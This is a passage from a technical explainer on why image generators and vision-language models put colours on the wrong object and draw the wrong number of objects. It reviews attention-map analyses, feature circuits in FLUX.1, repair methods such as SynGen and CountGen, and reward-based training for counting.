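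The Go test also made the early stages unusually easy, because each stone filled one token and two stones could never merge into one vector. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion and varied objects may add perception errors in real scenes. The sharp drop in VLM accuracy when objects are tiny or partly hidden suggests that they do. For a few well-separated items, the evidence favours a failure late in the process. For longer texts and larger numbers, Shan and colleagues give good reason to think that the total is already imprecise. In crowded images, the model may never have separated the objects.

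Pang and colleagues argue that more data alone will not solve the problem, and that models need a design or training method that gives images and text a common representation of number. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that training on larger counts might only move the limit, since the small model got every visual count right within its trained range and failed as soon as it went beyond it. Moving the limit could be enough for many practical purposes, because the best VLMs already count well in ordinary photographs. But it would not give a model the rule a child learns, which still works for the next number.

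## How colours end up on the wrong object in image generators

A VLM identifies the colours of objects already in the picture, while an image generator starts from noise. Given the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the generator has to position both objects and give each the right colour, partly at the same time.

### How image positions attend to words

Older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 use cross-attention to link words to parts of the image. Cross-attention gives each word of the prompt a weight at each image position. A word's weights form its attention map, which shows where in the picture the word has influence. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", the maps for "red" and "apple" should cover one region and the maps for "blue" and "cup" another.

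The weights at each position add up to one, so more weight on one colour word leaves less for the other. Suppose a position in the cup matches "blue" better than "red" by $m$, after the scaling by $\sqrt d$. "Red" then gets a share of $1/(1+e^m)$ of the weight on the two colour words, which is 5 per cent if $m = 3$, 27 per cent if $m = 1$, and half if $m = 0$. The lookup returns a blend in these proportions, so if the map for "red" spreads over both objects, the cup may come out purple, patchy or entirely red.

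A cup position can avoid attending to "red" only if the key for "red" contains some information linking the word to the apple and the position's query identifies it as part of the cup. The first condition depends on the text encoder, so faults in the text encoding can cause leakage. The second is hard to meet in the early steps, when the position is still mostly noise.

*Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of errors that occur when the maps are wrong. For "a teal cup and a pink spoon", the map for "pink" covered some flowers instead of the spoon. Asked for a hot-pink suitcase and a tomato-coloured hat, a generator drew a tomato-coloured suitcase. Asked for a cornflower-blue gift box with a mint-green ribbon, models blended the two colours into a greenish blue.

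A colour word can also shift a noun's attention map. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, gave pictures of a carrot beside an eggplant to Stable Diffusion 2 and computed the map for the word "carrot". With the text "an orange carrot and another object", attention fell on the carrot. With "a purple carrot and another object", it moved to the eggplant. In pictures with unnatural colours, attention also went to whichever object had the colour in the text. The shift probably happens because the encoder mixes the colour into the vector for "carrot", so its key matches purple things as well as carrots.

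### Words and image in one attention step

Current diffusion transformers replace cross-attention with joint attention. The output at an image position is now one weighted average over words and over other image positions:

$$\text{output}_u=\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{text}}\alpha_{uw}v_w+\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{image}}\alpha_{up}v_p$$

Each image position's attention weights, across text and image, add up to one. In FLUX.1, an open model from 2024, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 1,024 image positions and 512 text tokens, and most of the text tokens are padding when the prompt is short. "Red" and "blue" therefore compete for weight with the rest of the picture as well as with each other. If part of the cup has already turned red, neighbouring positions can copy the colour from it without using the word. In older generators, this copying could happen in separate attention layers between image positions.

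The image also affects the word vectors, so the vector for "red" can take in information from the region where an apple is forming. This could help it attach to that region, but it can also take in mistakes. *Draw and Tell* (Khan, Chen and Song, 2026) cites research in which the text tokens drifted as the image formed and fed errors in the image back into the instructions.

FLUX.1 also uses a single CLIP vector summarising the prompt to help rescale the activations. This rescaling is the same at every image position, so it can make the whole picture redder but cannot assign red to a particular object, such as an apple.

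According to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026), the earlier ConceptAttention method showed that attention layers in diffusion transformers contain features that mark where a concept appears in the image. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output of joint attention is a plain sum. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses this to split what each attention head adds to the image into a part that comes from the words and a part that comes from the rest of the picture. Researchers can then swap single parts between two prompts that differ in one attribute.

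### Tracing features from words to image regions

Attention maps show where a word has influence, but not what information it passes on or what later layers do with it. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced this information in FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that makes an image in four denoising steps.

The researchers first trained transcoders, one for the text tokens and one for the image tokens in each of the first 16 blocks. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to reproduce what one feed-forward network does, using only a few of its 49,152 units, called features, at a time. Because so few are active, people can often tell what a feature stands for from the words or image patches that activate it most.

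They then picked a target, such as a feature that is active on blue regions, at one image position and one denoising step. They replaced the feed-forward networks with transcoders and held the attention weights at the values from that run. With the set of active features also fixed, everything left is linear, so the input to the target is a sum:

$$h^{*}=b+\sum_i z_i\,w_i+\text{other terms}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of an earlier feature, $w_i$ measures how strongly its output reaches the target along all paths, and $b$ is a constant. The other terms cover the raw inputs and the transcoders' errors. Each product $z_iw_i$ is one feature's contribution, which can be positive or negative. Repeating the calculation for the strongest contributors gives a graph, or circuit, from the words to a region of the image.

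In the last stage, a causal intervention, the researchers multiplied a feature's activation by some factor, let the model finish the picture and judged the result. A factor of 30 amplifies the feature, and a negative factor reverses its effect.

### Which denoising steps decide the colour

The prompt's words matter mainly at the start of generation. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 targets at each of the four steps. The text tokens' share of the total contribution fell from 89.9 per cent at the first step to 5.4 per cent at the last, while the image's share rose. The image's low share at the start is unsurprising because the image is then noise, but the researchers confirmed the pattern by intervention. Reversing the features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of 36 images when done in the first two steps, and from none when done in the last two.

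The decline was just as steep in FLUX.1-dev, which takes more steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it was slower, and the text still supplied about 36 per cent at the end. That model would have more time both to correct a colour from the prompt and to leak one onto the wrong object.

These tests used objects and painting styles, so they do not show exactly when a colour attaches to an object. Earlier research cited by Mazur and colleagues found that the first steps set the composition and the middle steps set the style. In *CoBind*, Chen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) propose a similar order for binding, in which layout forms in roughly the first 30 per cent of the process, colours and other attributes attach to their objects between 30 and 70 per cent, and texture and detail fill in after that. This order is plausible because a colour needs a region to attach to, but the paper states that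 its experiments are not yet complete, so its result tables are not evidence for the schedule. Repairs also tend to act early. For example, *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adjusts selected attention heads in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium only during the first 15 of 30 steps.

Fathi and colleagues studied timing by using a generator as a classifier. They added noise to a picture, asked Stable Diffusion 2 to predict that noise under several candidate texts, and chose the text with the smallest error. The model's noise levels run from 0 to 999, and generation starts at the noisy end. A typical picture showed two fruits, and the candidate texts each gave one of them a different colour.

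When the fruits had their natural colours, the diffusion classifier chose the right colour 21 per cent of the time and the other fruit's colour 64 per cent of the time. OpenCLIP, a CLIP-type model with the same text encoder, did worse, choosing the other fruit's colour 87 per cent of the time. With unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, the diffusion classifier chose the right colour 62 per cent of the time and the other fruit's colour 34 per cent of the time.

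The researchers then compared the prediction error in the region of the named object with the error in the region of the other object, the distractor. For natural colours, the error fell mostly on the distractor at noise levels of 600 and above, most strongly near 800. They interpret this as misbinding. In their view, the word "carrot" already accounts for the orange colour, so any remaining mismatch moves to the eggplant. For unnatural colours, the error above 600 fell mostly on the named object instead.

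This is indirect evidence that the model assigns colours to objects, rightly or wrongly, while the picture is still very noisy. The texts named the carrot but called the eggplant only "another object", so the model may have made larger errors on the eggplant because the text did not describe it. A carrot of the wrong colour would also raise the error on the carrot, which would explain the reversal without any misbinding. In a more direct check, Fathi and colleagues had the model redraw a picture of a table and a clock with the text "a square table and another object", and square forms appeared on the round clock. That is a single example, and classifying a finished picture is a different task from drawing one.

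### The stray red in the circuit for a blue cup

Mazur and colleagues found a feature in FLUX.1-schnell that is active on red regions of any object. Its input comes mainly from the text tokens for the word "red", for neighbouring colours such as orange and purple, and for things that are usually red, such as tomatoes.

The colour word in a simple prompt is hard to override. With the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", reversing the red features mostly produced a green apple, and amplifying blue features changed nothing. Doing both produced a blue apple for three of five random seeds (each seed gives a different starting noise).

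The text tokens also seem to carry the right groupings in many cases. When the prompt described a red house on the left and a blue car on the right, the circuit for red contained a feature for "left". When the prompt swapped the sides, the circuit contained a feature for "right" instead. The grouping is not perfect, though. For "a red apple and a blue cup", the circuit for blue included a few red features from the text, but their contributions were 10 to 100 times weaker than those of the main features.

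To test whether such weak signals could cause leakage, researchers amplified them. With the apple and cup, amplifying the signals by a factor of 100 turned the cup red for three of five seeds. For the other two seeds, the stray features were missing from the circuit, and the amplification coloured the background instead.

The larger test used 16 prompts, each with a red and a blue object, and five seeds per prompt, for 80 images at each strength. One annotator compared each image with the unmodified version without knowing which strength had produced it. At a factor of 30, the blue object turned red in 25 per cent of the images and the surroundings in 62.5 per cent. At a factor of 100, the rates were 20 and 65 per cent. A VLM's ratings of the same images gave 32.5 and 55 per cent at a factor of 100, so the exact rates depend on the rater, but in both sets of ratings the surroundings turned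 red more often than the blue object.

The test shows that red information from the text can reach the blue object and recolour it, but not that leakage normally happens this way. The stray signals are tiny before amplification, and the researchers did not compare them with red features from outside the blue circuit, which might tint the picture just as often. The frequent red backgrounds suggest that much of the effect comes from adding more red to the whole image.

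The method also holds the attention weights fixed, so a circuit can show that red reached the cup but not why the cup's positions attended to "red", which is the step that matters most for leakage. For targets in the image, the identified features supply only 46 per cent of the input, and transcoder errors and omitted sources supply another 30 per cent. The circuits also stop at block 16 of FLUX.1-schnell's 57.

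The same circuits better explain a related error. FLUX.1-schnell usually draws a white stop sign as red, because the words "stop sign" activate the red feature more strongly than "white" suppresses it. The result is also an object in the wrong colour, but it isn't a binding error, because the red belongs to no other object in the prompt. Mazur and colleagues tested eight prompts that asked for an unusual colour, with 30 seeds each, and suppressed different sets of features. The figures are percentages of images.

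| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| The red image feature | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus three features often active with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| The same, plus three features from its circuit | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The difference in requested colour between the last two rows is small enough to be chance. The circuit's advantage is that it damaged fewer objects, though it still destroyed the object in all 30 images of a blue strawberry, perhaps because red is part of how the model recognises a strawberry.

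An object's usual colour and colour leaking from another word in the prompt could add up, because both feed the same colour feature. A blue apple beside a red cup should then be harder to draw than a red apple beside a blue cup, because the apple's positions would receive red both from the usual colour of apples and from the word "red" meant for the cup.

### Near and distant colours

To study colour leakage without interference from objects' usual colours, Shomer Chai and colleagues excluded objects with a strong colour of their own, such as bananas. They started with 35 colour names that Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 could reliably draw on a single object, then paired each colour with three similar and three very different ones in prompts such as "a teal colored hat and a blanched-almond colored backpack".

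A segmentation network outlined each object in a picture, and an algorithm grouped the object's colours. The object passed the test if the group nearest the requested colour was within 10 units of that colour in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances match perceived differences. The test requires a close match in shade, and models passed only about half of the prompts with a single object. However, it can miss partial colour leakage, because a cup that is half blue and half red can still pass as blue.

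Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the requested colour to 61 per cent of single objects, 33 per cent of objects in pairs with near colours and 26 per cent in pairs with distant colours. Leakage would produce this order, because a cup that takes on some of its neighbour's colour ends up further from its target when the two colours are distant. Also accepting the colour requested for the other object confirmed this, raising the score on distant pairs from 26 to 50 per cent. About a third of the objects that had failed were therefore close to the colour requested for their partner.

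That last figure includes swaps, where each object has the other's colour, and pictures where both objects have the same colour. It also includes some shades that are correct by luck, though this is rare when the two colours are very different.

FLUX.1-dev was much steadier, scoring 56 per cent on single objects, 54 on near pairs and 49 on distant pairs. Most of its errors were therefore in the exact shade, which it also got wrong on single objects. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* also suggests that colour is now the easiest property to bind. On the binding prompts of T2I-CompBench, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.79 for colour, 0.64 for texture and 0.50 for shape.

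### Repairing the attention maps

If overlapping attention maps cause leakage, moving the maps apart while the picture forms should reduce it. Hila Chefer and colleagues introduced this kind of repair in 2023 with Attend-and-Excite, which raises the attention that each object word receives so that no object goes missing, but does not tie colours to their objects. SynGen, which Royi Rassin and colleagues published the same year, adds a link between each colour and its object.

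1. A parser finds which word describes which noun, giving the pairs red–apple and blue–cup.
2. At a denoising step, the generator runs on the current noisy image, and the method records the attention maps of the four words.
3. The method computes a loss that is low when paired words have similar maps and unrelated words have different ones. If $d$ measures how much two maps differ, the loss is in outline

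$$L=d(\text{red},\text{apple})+d(\text{blue},\text{cup})-d(\text{red},\text{cup})-d(\text{blue},\text{apple})-d(\text{red},\text{blue})$$

4. It works out how small changes to the noisy image $z$ would affect the loss, and nudges the image in the direction that lowers it: $z\leftarrow z-\gamma\,\partial L/\partial z$, where $\gamma$ sets the size of the nudge.
5. The generator denoises the nudged image as usual, and the method repeats the procedure at the next step. The generator's weights never change.

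Shomer Chai and colleagues compared SynGen and four other fixes with the models they were built on. The table gives the average colour error on single objects in CIELAB units (lower is better), followed by the percentage of objects with the right colour.

| Model | Colour error, one object | Right, one object | Right, near pair | Right, distant pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 12.0 | 51 | 38 | 28 |
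| with Attend-and-Excite | 14.1 | 55 | 46 | 38 |
| with Structured Diffusion | 12.9 | 58 | 39 | 39 |
| with SynGen | 13.3 | 45 | 49 | 56 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.9 | 53 | 36 | 30 |
| with Rich Text | 22.2 | 29 | 35 | 30 |
| with Bounded Attention | 15.7 | 43 | 55 | 29 |

SynGen doubled accuracy on distant pairs, from 28 to 56 per cent. This is the best evidence here that the maps matter, because the method is designed only to rearrange them. It is not proof, since the nudges change the noisy image and may affect colour in other ways. SynGen gained less on near pairs. The researchers suggest this is because forcing the maps apart exaggerates the difference between colours that should be similar.

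All five repairs increased the average colour error on single objects, where colour has no other object to leak to. The increase ranged from about one unit with Structured Diffusion and SynGen to ten with Rich Text. By pass rate, only three did worse, while Attend-and-Excite and Structured Diffusion did slightly better. The extra loss probably pushes the noisy image away from the kind the generator learned to denoise, which reduces accuracy even when there is no leak to fix.

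Shomer Chai and colleagues propose a repair that edits a finished picture. It first replays the process with the colours removed from the prompt, leaving "a cup and a spoon". It then pulls the map for "teal" towards the replay's map for "cup", and the map for "pink" towards the one for "spoon", rather than pushing maps apart. A second loss compares each object's average colour with an exact colour value supplied by the user. On distant pairs, the method raised accuracy by 24 points for pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and by 14 points for those from FLUX.1-dev. Some of the gain must come from the exact colour values, which a text prompt does not contain.

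Chen and colleagues' CoBind method also tries to avoid needless interference. It measures how much of the attention map for "red" already lies inside the apple's region, and reduces its nudges as this share grows. The researchers have not yet shown that this works. They also point out a limit of all methods based on word maps. A prompt for a red dog and a blue dog uses the same noun for both animals, so their maps may merge, leaving no separate "dog" region for either colour to attach to.

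### Training a generator to describe its pictures

Changing the generator's weights removes the need to intervene in each picture. The usual training loss compares the generator's prediction with the correct one number by number. According to Khan and colleagues, this loss penalises a flower of uncertain colour only slightly. A written description has to name a definite colour, so "purple bird" is a clear error where the true description says "yellow bird".

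They therefore trained two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2-Klein-4B, to write a description of each picture while drawing it. The description is a set of extra text vectors that start as noise, and the generator denoises them together with the image. A small language-model layer turns the vectors into words, and the training penalises wrong words. The description can attend to the prompt and the image, but neither can attend to the description. The description therefore affects the pictures only by changing the weights it shares with the image, and users can switch it off after training.

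The training set had 114,700 images with long descriptions, 99 per cent of which gave the objects' colours. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on the same images and noise without the descriptions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium passed 53.8 per cent of GenEval's two-colour prompts before training, 62.3 per cent after the control training and 67.0 per cent after learning to describe the images. For FLUX.2-Klein-4B, the figures were 59.0, 63.5 and 68.8 per cent. About half of the improvement came from training on the images alone.

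The rest of the improvement seems to depend on writing the descriptions. Adding them to the prompts gave 63.0 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, hardly better than the control. Training the generator's internal vectors to resemble those of the descriptions gave 61.3 or 63.8 per cent, depending on which vectors the researchers used.

To see which errors had changed, Khan and colleagues compared the two trained versions of each generator on 400 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt and seed. In 148 pairs across both generators, GenEval accepted only one of the two images. They sorted the rejected images by the error the detector found.

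| Reason for rejection | Control rejected | Draw and Tell rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One object has the other's colour | 30 | 14 |
| Some other wrong colour | 36 | 25 |
| An object is missing | 28 | 15 |
| Total | 94 | 54 |

Leakage fell by about half, but missing objects fell almost as much, so the training affects more than binding. The table also omits the prompts that both versions failed. The pass rates imply about 100 of these for each generator, more than the number of pairs on which the versions differed.

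GenEval's detector often misreads colours, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results less favourably without knowing which model had made each picture. It agreed with the detector's choice in only 79 of the 148 pairs, and over all 800 pairs it gave each version 220 wins. Its preferences for Draw and Tell were more often because the objects were present, recognisable and in their own colours, while its preferences for the control were more often because the colour covered more of the object. The improvement in binding may therefore be real, but it is too small to show in an overall comparison of how well the colours came out.

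The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Khan and colleagues argue that writing a correct description forces the vectors behind the image to keep each colour with its object. But when they blocked the description's access to the image, the quality of the description hardly changed, whereas blocking its access to the prompt made it clearly worse. The model evidently writes most of the description from the prompt. Training the generator to write descriptions may therefore improve how it processes the prompt more than how it represents the objects in the image.

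## Why image generators draw the wrong number of objects

An image generator gets a colour right if the region that the colour word describes attends to that word. This doesn't work for numbers, because no single region in a picture of seven candles is "seven". The number of candles depends on how many regions turn into candles, and a diffusion model has no step in which it counts them and compares the total with the prompt.

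Training does little to change this. Current generators learn to recover a training image $x_0$ from a blend of that image and noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the clean picture). At $t=0.5$, a training picture of seven candles still shows seven faint candles, so the model can remove the noise without using the word "seven". The word helps only when $t$ is close to 1 and the candles have almost vanished. Generation starts from noise that contains no candles. The model develops whichever chance patterns look most like candles, and it was seldom trained to make their number match the prompt.

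### When the number becomes fixed

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, measured when the number word affects the count. They generated a picture, then regenerated it from the same starting noise with a different number word for only five or six of the 40 or 50 denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SDXL and FLUX.2-Klein-4B, swapping in a word for a small number moved the count towards that number only when the swap came in the first steps.

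SDXL seems to separate individual objects later than that. In *Make It Count*, Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024) looked for activations that distinguish identical objects. In one self-attention layer, where image positions attend to one another, each object had its own pattern from about halfway through the noise schedule. Before that, the patterns for some of the eggs in a picture still looked alike. The number in the prompt has therefore largely stopped having an effect by the time SDXL represents separate objects that could be counted. The timing is approximate because the evidence for it is a visual comparison.

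### Larger models and more pictures

If generators miscounted only because they had trained on too few accurately labelled pictures, training on more should fix the problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* with pictures they made themselves, because photographs of crowds rarely come with exact counts. They pasted 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing at random places on a grey background, without overlap. They then fine-tuned three generators, with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on sets of 1,000 to 500,000 such pictures.

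The test was to draw 1 to 50 rabbits, which did not appear in the training pictures. An automatic counter, which was 99.8 per cent accurate on such pictures, checked the results. The table gives the average error in the number of rabbits.

| Training pictures | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
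| 5,000 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 500,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The first thousand training pictures cut the error by about 70 per cent, and the next 499,000 did not reduce it further. The share of pictures with the exact number of objects stayed below 23 per cent in every run. FLUX.1-dev, trained on 5,000 pictures, drew the right number for 78 per cent of requests for up to 10 objects, but for less than 4 per cent of requests for more than 20.

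Zhao and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in diffusion models, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because they trained only a small add-on to each model's weights. They also trained for 10,000 steps of 64 pictures each, so they used each picture in the largest set only about once. However, the models did just as badly on kinds of object they had trained on, which a shortage of examples would not explain.

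In a variation on the experiment, the objects in the training pictures filled a fixed grid in order from the top left, and exact accuracy rose from 18–20 per cent to 36–53 per cent. With a grid, each cell can be filled independently of the others, since the fifteenth cell holds a rabbit whenever the requested number is at least 15. With random placement, whether a spot should hold a rabbit depends on how many other spots do. Coordinating distant regions therefore accounts for much of the difficulty, although the models still failed on about half of the requests or more with the grid.

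FLUX.1-dev was also poor at recognising numbers. Zhao and colleagues used it as a classifier, as Fathi and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 2, and had it choose among 50 captions for pictures of one to fifty rabbits. The fine-tuned model chose the right caption 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for guessing. The original model seemed to sort the pictures only into "few" and "many".

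### What the starting noise decides

To see what determines the number instead, Zhao and colleagues combined 100 samples of starting noise with 3,000 prompts each and generated 300,000 pictures with the fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, most noise samples tended to produce a particular number regardless of the prompt, such as 23 for one sample and 40 for another. Each sample tended to produce the same number in a model trained on 20 times as many pictures. Pictures from the same noise also had objects in nearly the same places, and when one picture had an extra object, the others usually stayed where they were.

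Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the noise sets the layout and the text determines which places are filled. But the favourites come from a range where the model almost never succeeds. For small numbers, the number word usually overrides the noise.

Yue and Vance tested five generators without extra training and reached a different conclusion about large numbers. They kept the object and the noise the same, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether the larger request gave more objects. People who did not know the requested number counted the objects in each picture. The table leaves out pairs with equal counts, so a model whose output doesn't depend on the number would score 50 in the first two columns. For comparison, the last row shows a simulated generator that aims for the right number but typically misses by 30 to 45 per cent.

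| Generator | More objects for the larger request, 2–8 (%) | More objects for the larger request, 12–25 (%) | Exact count, 12–30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80 | 57 | 4 |
| SDXL | 89 | 65 | 3 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-4B | 89 | 73 | 13 |
| Qwen-Image | 99 | 78 | 21 |
| Simulated rough estimator | 85–92 | 72–80 | 5–7 |

When asked for more than ten objects, Qwen-Image and FLUX.2-Klein-4B still roughly follow the requested number, while FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium hardly follow it at all. Exact scores hide this difference, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is exact almost as often as the rough estimator even though its counts depend much less on the number requested. People counted only 16 kinds of object per model, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain.

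In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, putting a new number above ten in the prompt kept the layout, but the count changed about as much as it did with completely new noise, and fell as often as it rose. Yue and Vance then replaced only the noise patterns smaller than an eighth of the picture. The layout again stayed the same, and the count changed about two thirds as much as it did with a new number. The coarse part of the noise therefore sets the layout, while small details decide whether a crowd has, for example, 14 members or 19.

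The two studies probably disagree because Zhao and colleagues had trained their model on simple, well-separated drawings, and they report that this training strengthened its reliance on the noise. Both studies report that the noise strongly influences where objects go.

The number word reaches the model. A simple probe of the text encoder's summary vector correctly identified the greater of two large numbers 89 per cent of the time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can also draw crowds. After Yue and Vance fine-tuned it on crowded pictures paired with deliberately shuffled numbers, it drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25. It lacks a link between a particular large number and a crowd of that size.

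### Extra fingers

Generators miscount even when there is no number word to misread, as their images of hands show. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models without prompts on three sets of images that follow strict counting rules. Two sets had 30,000 images each, one of triangles, squares and pentagons and the other of rendered mugs, apples and clocks. Every image in these two sets had at least one object and no two of the same kind. The third set had 5,050 photographs of hands, each showing five fingers.

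The models broke these rules, drawing two apples, an empty table or a hand with six fingers. Fu and colleagues then varied the solver, the procedure that uses the model's predictions to turn noise into a picture. A first-order solver uses one prediction per step, and a second-order solver uses an extra one to follow the path from noise to picture more accurately. The older method in the last row takes 1,000 small steps and adds fresh noise along the way. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers only hands clear enough to count.

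| Solver | Steps | Wrong count, shapes | Wrong count, household objects | Wrong count, all hands | Hands too distorted to count | Wrong count, clear hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| Second-order | 25 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Second-order | 100 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 16.9 |
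| With fresh noise | 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

More steps reduced errors with shapes and household objects, but Fu and colleagues report that they often increased errors with fingers. Extra steps turned many distorted hands into clear ones, some with the wrong number of fingers, and the last column suggests that this explains much of the increase. Among clear hands, the error rate barely changed. Only the slowest method substantially reduced both distorted hands and wrong finger counts, perhaps because fresh noise lets the model revise earlier mistakes.

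Fu and colleagues also tried starting from training images almost completely buried in noise, instead of from pure noise, which leaves a faint trace of a real layout. With the faster solvers, this cut errors with shapes by 30 to 38 per cent but hardly affected errors with fingers. A coarse layout can set the positions of separate shapes, but the number of fingers depends on finer detail.

Extra fingers are a counting error with a local cause. Each finger looks right beside the next, so a hand with six fingers can consist entirely of plausible patches. Fu and colleagues cite a hypothesis that such errors arise when a model interpolates between distinct kinds of training image. For hands, the model might combine fingers from two slightly different poses.

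Standard measures of image quality are poor indicators of miscounting. They correlated closely with the share of distorted hands but had no consistent relationship with wrong finger counts. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern when they prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for hands and counted only those with six or more fingers as errors.

Their remedy is to train the model to produce an outline mask with each photograph, since separate fingers are easier to represent in a plain silhouette. With the second-order solver and 50 steps, the share of images with the wrong number of fingers fell from 16.0 to 9.7 per cent, although the images scored worse on the standard measure of resemblance to real photographs. The method worked less well in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it reduced miscounts at 25 and 50 steps but increased them at 100.

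### Traces of a wrong count

A generator's activations may show early on that a picture will have the wrong number of objects. Boo, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CountSteer* using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which almost always fails when a prompt asks for more than four objects. They therefore used prompts for one to four objects and sorted 400 pictures by hand, half with the right count and half with the wrong one. In the first 10 of 50 steps, the cross-attention queries for the two groups were distinguishable.

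The researchers averaged the queries $h$ in each group and used the difference to steer new pictures:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\alpha$ adapts the strength of the push to each picture. Accuracy rose from 50 to 54 per cent on 100 test pictures, a gain of four pictures that chance could easily produce. The average error fell from 1.13 objects to 0.94.

Boo and colleagues conclude that the model is implicitly aware of its own counting accuracy. A simpler explanation is that a picture with too many potatoes has more positions that belong to potatoes, which changes the queries. The two groups would then differ even if the model never compared the count with the prompt. The result still supports the view that the number forms early.

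### Supplying the layout

The most successful remedies for large numbers give the model a layout, so it doesn't have to work one out from the number word. Zhao and colleagues marked one box in the starting noise for each requested object and reduced the noise inside the boxes to a tenth of its strength. After they fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with this modified noise, its exact accuracy on their synthetic test rose from 20.0 to 85.3 per cent overall, and from 3.8 to 75.0 per cent for more than 30 objects. Describing each object separately in the prompt raised overall accuracy only to 25.8 per cent.

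A gentler version, which adds a soft bump to the noise at each location, raised accuracy from 74.8 to 86.3 per cent on realistic scenes with two to six objects. Stronger changes gave better counts but less natural pictures. In all these methods, the program that places the boxes does the counting, and the generator only has to draw an object at each marked place.

Yue and Vance got a similar result without retraining the generator. They made a grid from copies of an object that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had drawn, added noise until only about 9 per cent of the signal remained, and let the model finish the picture. People counted the requested number of objects in 59 per cent of these images, compared with 4 per cent when the model had only the prompt. When the prompt and the grid gave different numbers, the three models they tested almost never drew the number in the prompt. When the prompt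 named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium usually redrew the grid with that object. But the grid is added after the steps in which number words affect the image, so the test does not directly compare the influence of the number word with that of the layout.

Binyamin and colleagues' method, CountGen, corrects the layout that the model has begun to draw.

1. SDXL generates the picture halfway, and the method groups its self-attention features into separate objects and counts them.
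2. If there are too many, it removes the smallest. If there are too few, a small network adds objects in natural places, such as a sixth kitten at the end of a row of five.
3. SDXL starts again from the beginning. The method nudges attention to the object's name into the corrected regions and limits the flow of information from those regions to the background.

For the second step, the researchers trained the network on about 10,000 pairs of pictures made from the same noise, with prompts that differed by one object. This worked because SDXL kept the layout similar when only the number changed.

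On 200 prompts for two to ten objects, human raters found the right number in 54 per cent of CountGen's pictures and 26 per cent of SDXL's. The gain shows that SDXL represents separate objects well enough for an outside program to count them. Some errors remained because SDXL drew several objects in a region meant for one, even when the layout was correct. Repeating the noun in the prompt, as in "a cat and a cat and a cat", reduced SDXL's accuracy to 18 per cent.

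*CountCluster* (2025) adjusts the noisy image so that the attention map for the object's name forms the requested number of clusters. It does this only in the first 10 of 50 steps, which fits the evidence that the number of objects becomes fixed early.

### Rewarding the right number

Another approach is to make the count part of the training objective. *ABACUS* (Mondal, Nag and Dutta, 2026) does this with a 3-billion-parameter model that both describes and draws pictures. Such models can correctly count four apples in an image and still fail to draw four, because counting and drawing use separate output branches with separate training objectives.

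The researchers first improved the counting branch and then froze it. For each prompt, the drawing branch made eight pictures, and the counting branch counted the objects in each. If the prompt asked for $c^*$ objects and the counter found $\hat c$, the reward was

$$R=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\hat c-c^*|}{c^*}\right)$$

plus a small bonus for attractive pictures. Training then made the drawing branch more likely to produce the better-scoring pictures.

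On CountGen's set of prompts, exact accuracy rose from 34 per cent in the original model to 71 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning on accurately labelled pictures reached only 45 per cent, and rewards from an external counter reached 62 per cent. Mondal and colleagues attribute the last nine points to the two branches improving together, but the counting branch was frozen, so it may just have counted more accurately than the external counter. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from adding any reward for correct counts. This suggests that small-number errors persist largely because the usual training objective barely penalises them.

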